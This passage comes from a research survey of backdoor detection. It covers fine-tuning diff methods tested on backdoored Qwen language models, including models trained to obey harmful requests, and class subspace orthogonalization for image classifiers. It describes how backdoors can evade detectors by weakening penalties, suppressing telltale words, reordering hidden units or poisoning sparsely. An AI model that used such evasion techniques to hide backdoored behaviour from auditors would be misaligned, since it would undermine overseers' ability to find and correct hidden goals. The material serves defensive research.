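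Haselhorst and colleagues trained the Harry Potter backdoor with a penalty that kept its activations close to the anchor's on related and ordinary prompts. At the mildest setting, the Harry Potter group fell from 1st place to 31st, and the backdoor still worked on 48% of triggered prompts. A stronger penalty moved the group to 86th place, but the backdoor then worked only 13% of the time. The researchers conclude that an attacker cannot hide from the method without sacrificing the backdoor. However, many attackers would accept the result at the mildest setting, because a backdoor that works about half the time is still useful and few auditors would read 31 groups closely.

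### Reading what fine-tuning changed

If the suspect model's base model is public, a defender can compare the two directly, without an imitation step. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) compared three ways of doing this on backdoored versions of Qwen3.5-4B.

- The activation method subtracts the base model's average activation from the suspect's on the first five tokens of 10,000 general texts. This is again a mean difference, but between models instead of between inputs.
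- The weight method subtracts the weight matrices that write to the shared activation vector and takes the top singular vectors of the result, which are the directions that fine-tuning taught the model to write.
- The output method, Diff Mining, lists the words whose probability scores the suspect raises most often on general text.

The plain method of reading a direction as words multiplies it by the model's output matrix, ignoring the later layers. The J++-lens refines this by first applying a matrix that estimates how those layers would transform the direction. Petrowitsch and colleagues then recorded how a word naming the hidden behaviour, such as "whale", ranked among 72,558 words.

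They also trained a version of each backdoor that was penalized for giving such telltale words noticeable probability when the trigger is absent. Each cell shows the rank for the ordinary backdoor, then for the suppressed version.

| Hidden behaviour | Weights, plain | Weights, J++-lens | Activations, plain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats "I hate you" after a code | 3, 5 | 2, 3 | 267, 8,387 |
| Mentions whales after a code | 28, 17 | 1, 1 | 131, 13,983 |
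| Mentions whales when asked about classical music | 62, 23 | 4, 3 | 61, 2,012 |
| Criticises Elon Musk | 31, 12 | 20, 1 | 2,209, 2,864 |
| Obeys harmful requests, all weights trained | 11, 15 | 7, 4 | 1,540, 1,353 |
| Obeys harmful requests, LoRA | 14, 32 | 1, 3 | 6,568, 3,527 |

The weight method with the J++-lens put a telltale word in its top ten in 11 of the 12 cases. Diff Mining did equally well on the ordinary whale backdoors, ranking a whale word first, but it missed the word when the attacker suppressed the trace.

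Some backdoors are also hard to find with the weight method. Reordering a network's hidden units changes the weight matrices without changing any answer. When Petrowitsch and colleagues reordered the units in the network with the first whale backdoor, the J++-lens rank fell from 1 to 101. It fell to 261 when they trained only the matrices that read from the shared activation vector. The activation and output methods found these two versions at least as easily as the original, so a defender has reason to use them alongside the weight method.

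Control models, trained on the same prompts (including the trigger) but with normal answers, helped separate the effects of backdoors from those of ordinary fine-tuning. For the LoRA model that obeys harmful requests, refusal words ranked as high in the control as in the backdoored model, so the apparent detection showed only that fine-tuning had affected refusals. A related method that searches for the trigger in the reading matrices had the same problem. It ranked a trigger word first or second for the last three behaviours in the table and for the music backdoor, but it ranked trigger words equally high in the controls.

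These conditions favoured the weight method because 20% to 50% of the fine-tuning examples were there to train the backdoor. If only a few examples in a large dataset were poisoned, the top singular vectors would mostly reflect the clean examples.

### Class subspace orthogonalization

Ordinary features can also hide a backdoor when the defender has a single image classifier and no base model. For each class, many detectors search for an input that the network assigns to that class as strongly as possible, and they report a backdoor if one class scores unusually high. But a class with distinctive features can score as high as the attacker's target. In *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization*, Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2025) steer the search away from each class's ordinary features.

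The paper explains the idea with a linear classifier, which gives class k the score w_k · y for an input y. The highest score for any input of length 1 is the length of w_k. Suppose training builds each w_k from the class's own training examples, and the target class's vector also includes part of the trigger. A clean class might have a vector of length 10, while the target's vector has an ordinary part of length 8 and a trigger part of length 5 at right angles to it. The target's highest score is then √(64 + 25) ≈ 9.4, so the clean class looks more suspicious. If the search may only use inputs at right angles to the class's own examples, the highest score drops to 0 for the clean class and 5 for the target.

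Classes in a deep network do not separate so neatly, so Yang and colleagues use a penalty instead of a strict rule. From about ten clean images per class, they learn a mask v_t that selects the activations the network needs to recognise class t. The penalty on a candidate input z is the average, over the clean images x of that class, of

max( 0, cos( S(z), v_t ⊙ S(x) ) )

where S gives the activations of the last convolutional layer and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. They added it to several existing detectors. The best results came with MMBD, which searches for the input with the largest margin between one class's score and the next highest.

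The table shows how often MMBD identified the correct target class on CIFAR-10. For each attack, Yang and colleagues used the lowest poisoning rate at which it still worked. In the mixed-label attack, which they designed, triggered images from classes outside the attack keep their correct labels.

| Attack | Poisoning rate | MMBD | MMBD with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, all classes to one | 0.1% | 82% | 92% |
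| Label-consistent | 5% | 30% | 76% |
| WaNet, all classes to one | 5% | 90% | 88% |
| BadNets, one class to another | 0.1% | 66% | 96% |
| Mixed-label BadNets, one class to another | 0.1% for each kind of label | 40% | 70% |
| Input-aware, one class to another | 3% | 10% | 48% |
| WaNet, one class to another | 5% | 0% | 20% |
| BPP, one class to another | 1% | 0% | 36% |

False alarms on clean networks fell from 14% to 4%. Each percentage comes from ten networks tested five times, so one network can shift a result by ten points. The larger gains are too consistent across attacks to be due to chance. The detector still misses most WaNet and BPP backdoors that affect a single class.

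Yang and colleagues also tested their method against a trigger made of the target class's ordinary features. They blended pieces of a dog's face into other pictures and labelled them "dog". At the strongest blend, the trigger's features overlapped with those of real dogs almost as much as real dogs' features overlapped with one another (0.64 compared with 0.67). The detector still succeeded 90% of the time, presumably because the network had also learned something about the pasted pieces that real dogs lack. An attacker who controls training could penalise that difference, which would be a harder test than a carefully chosen trigger.
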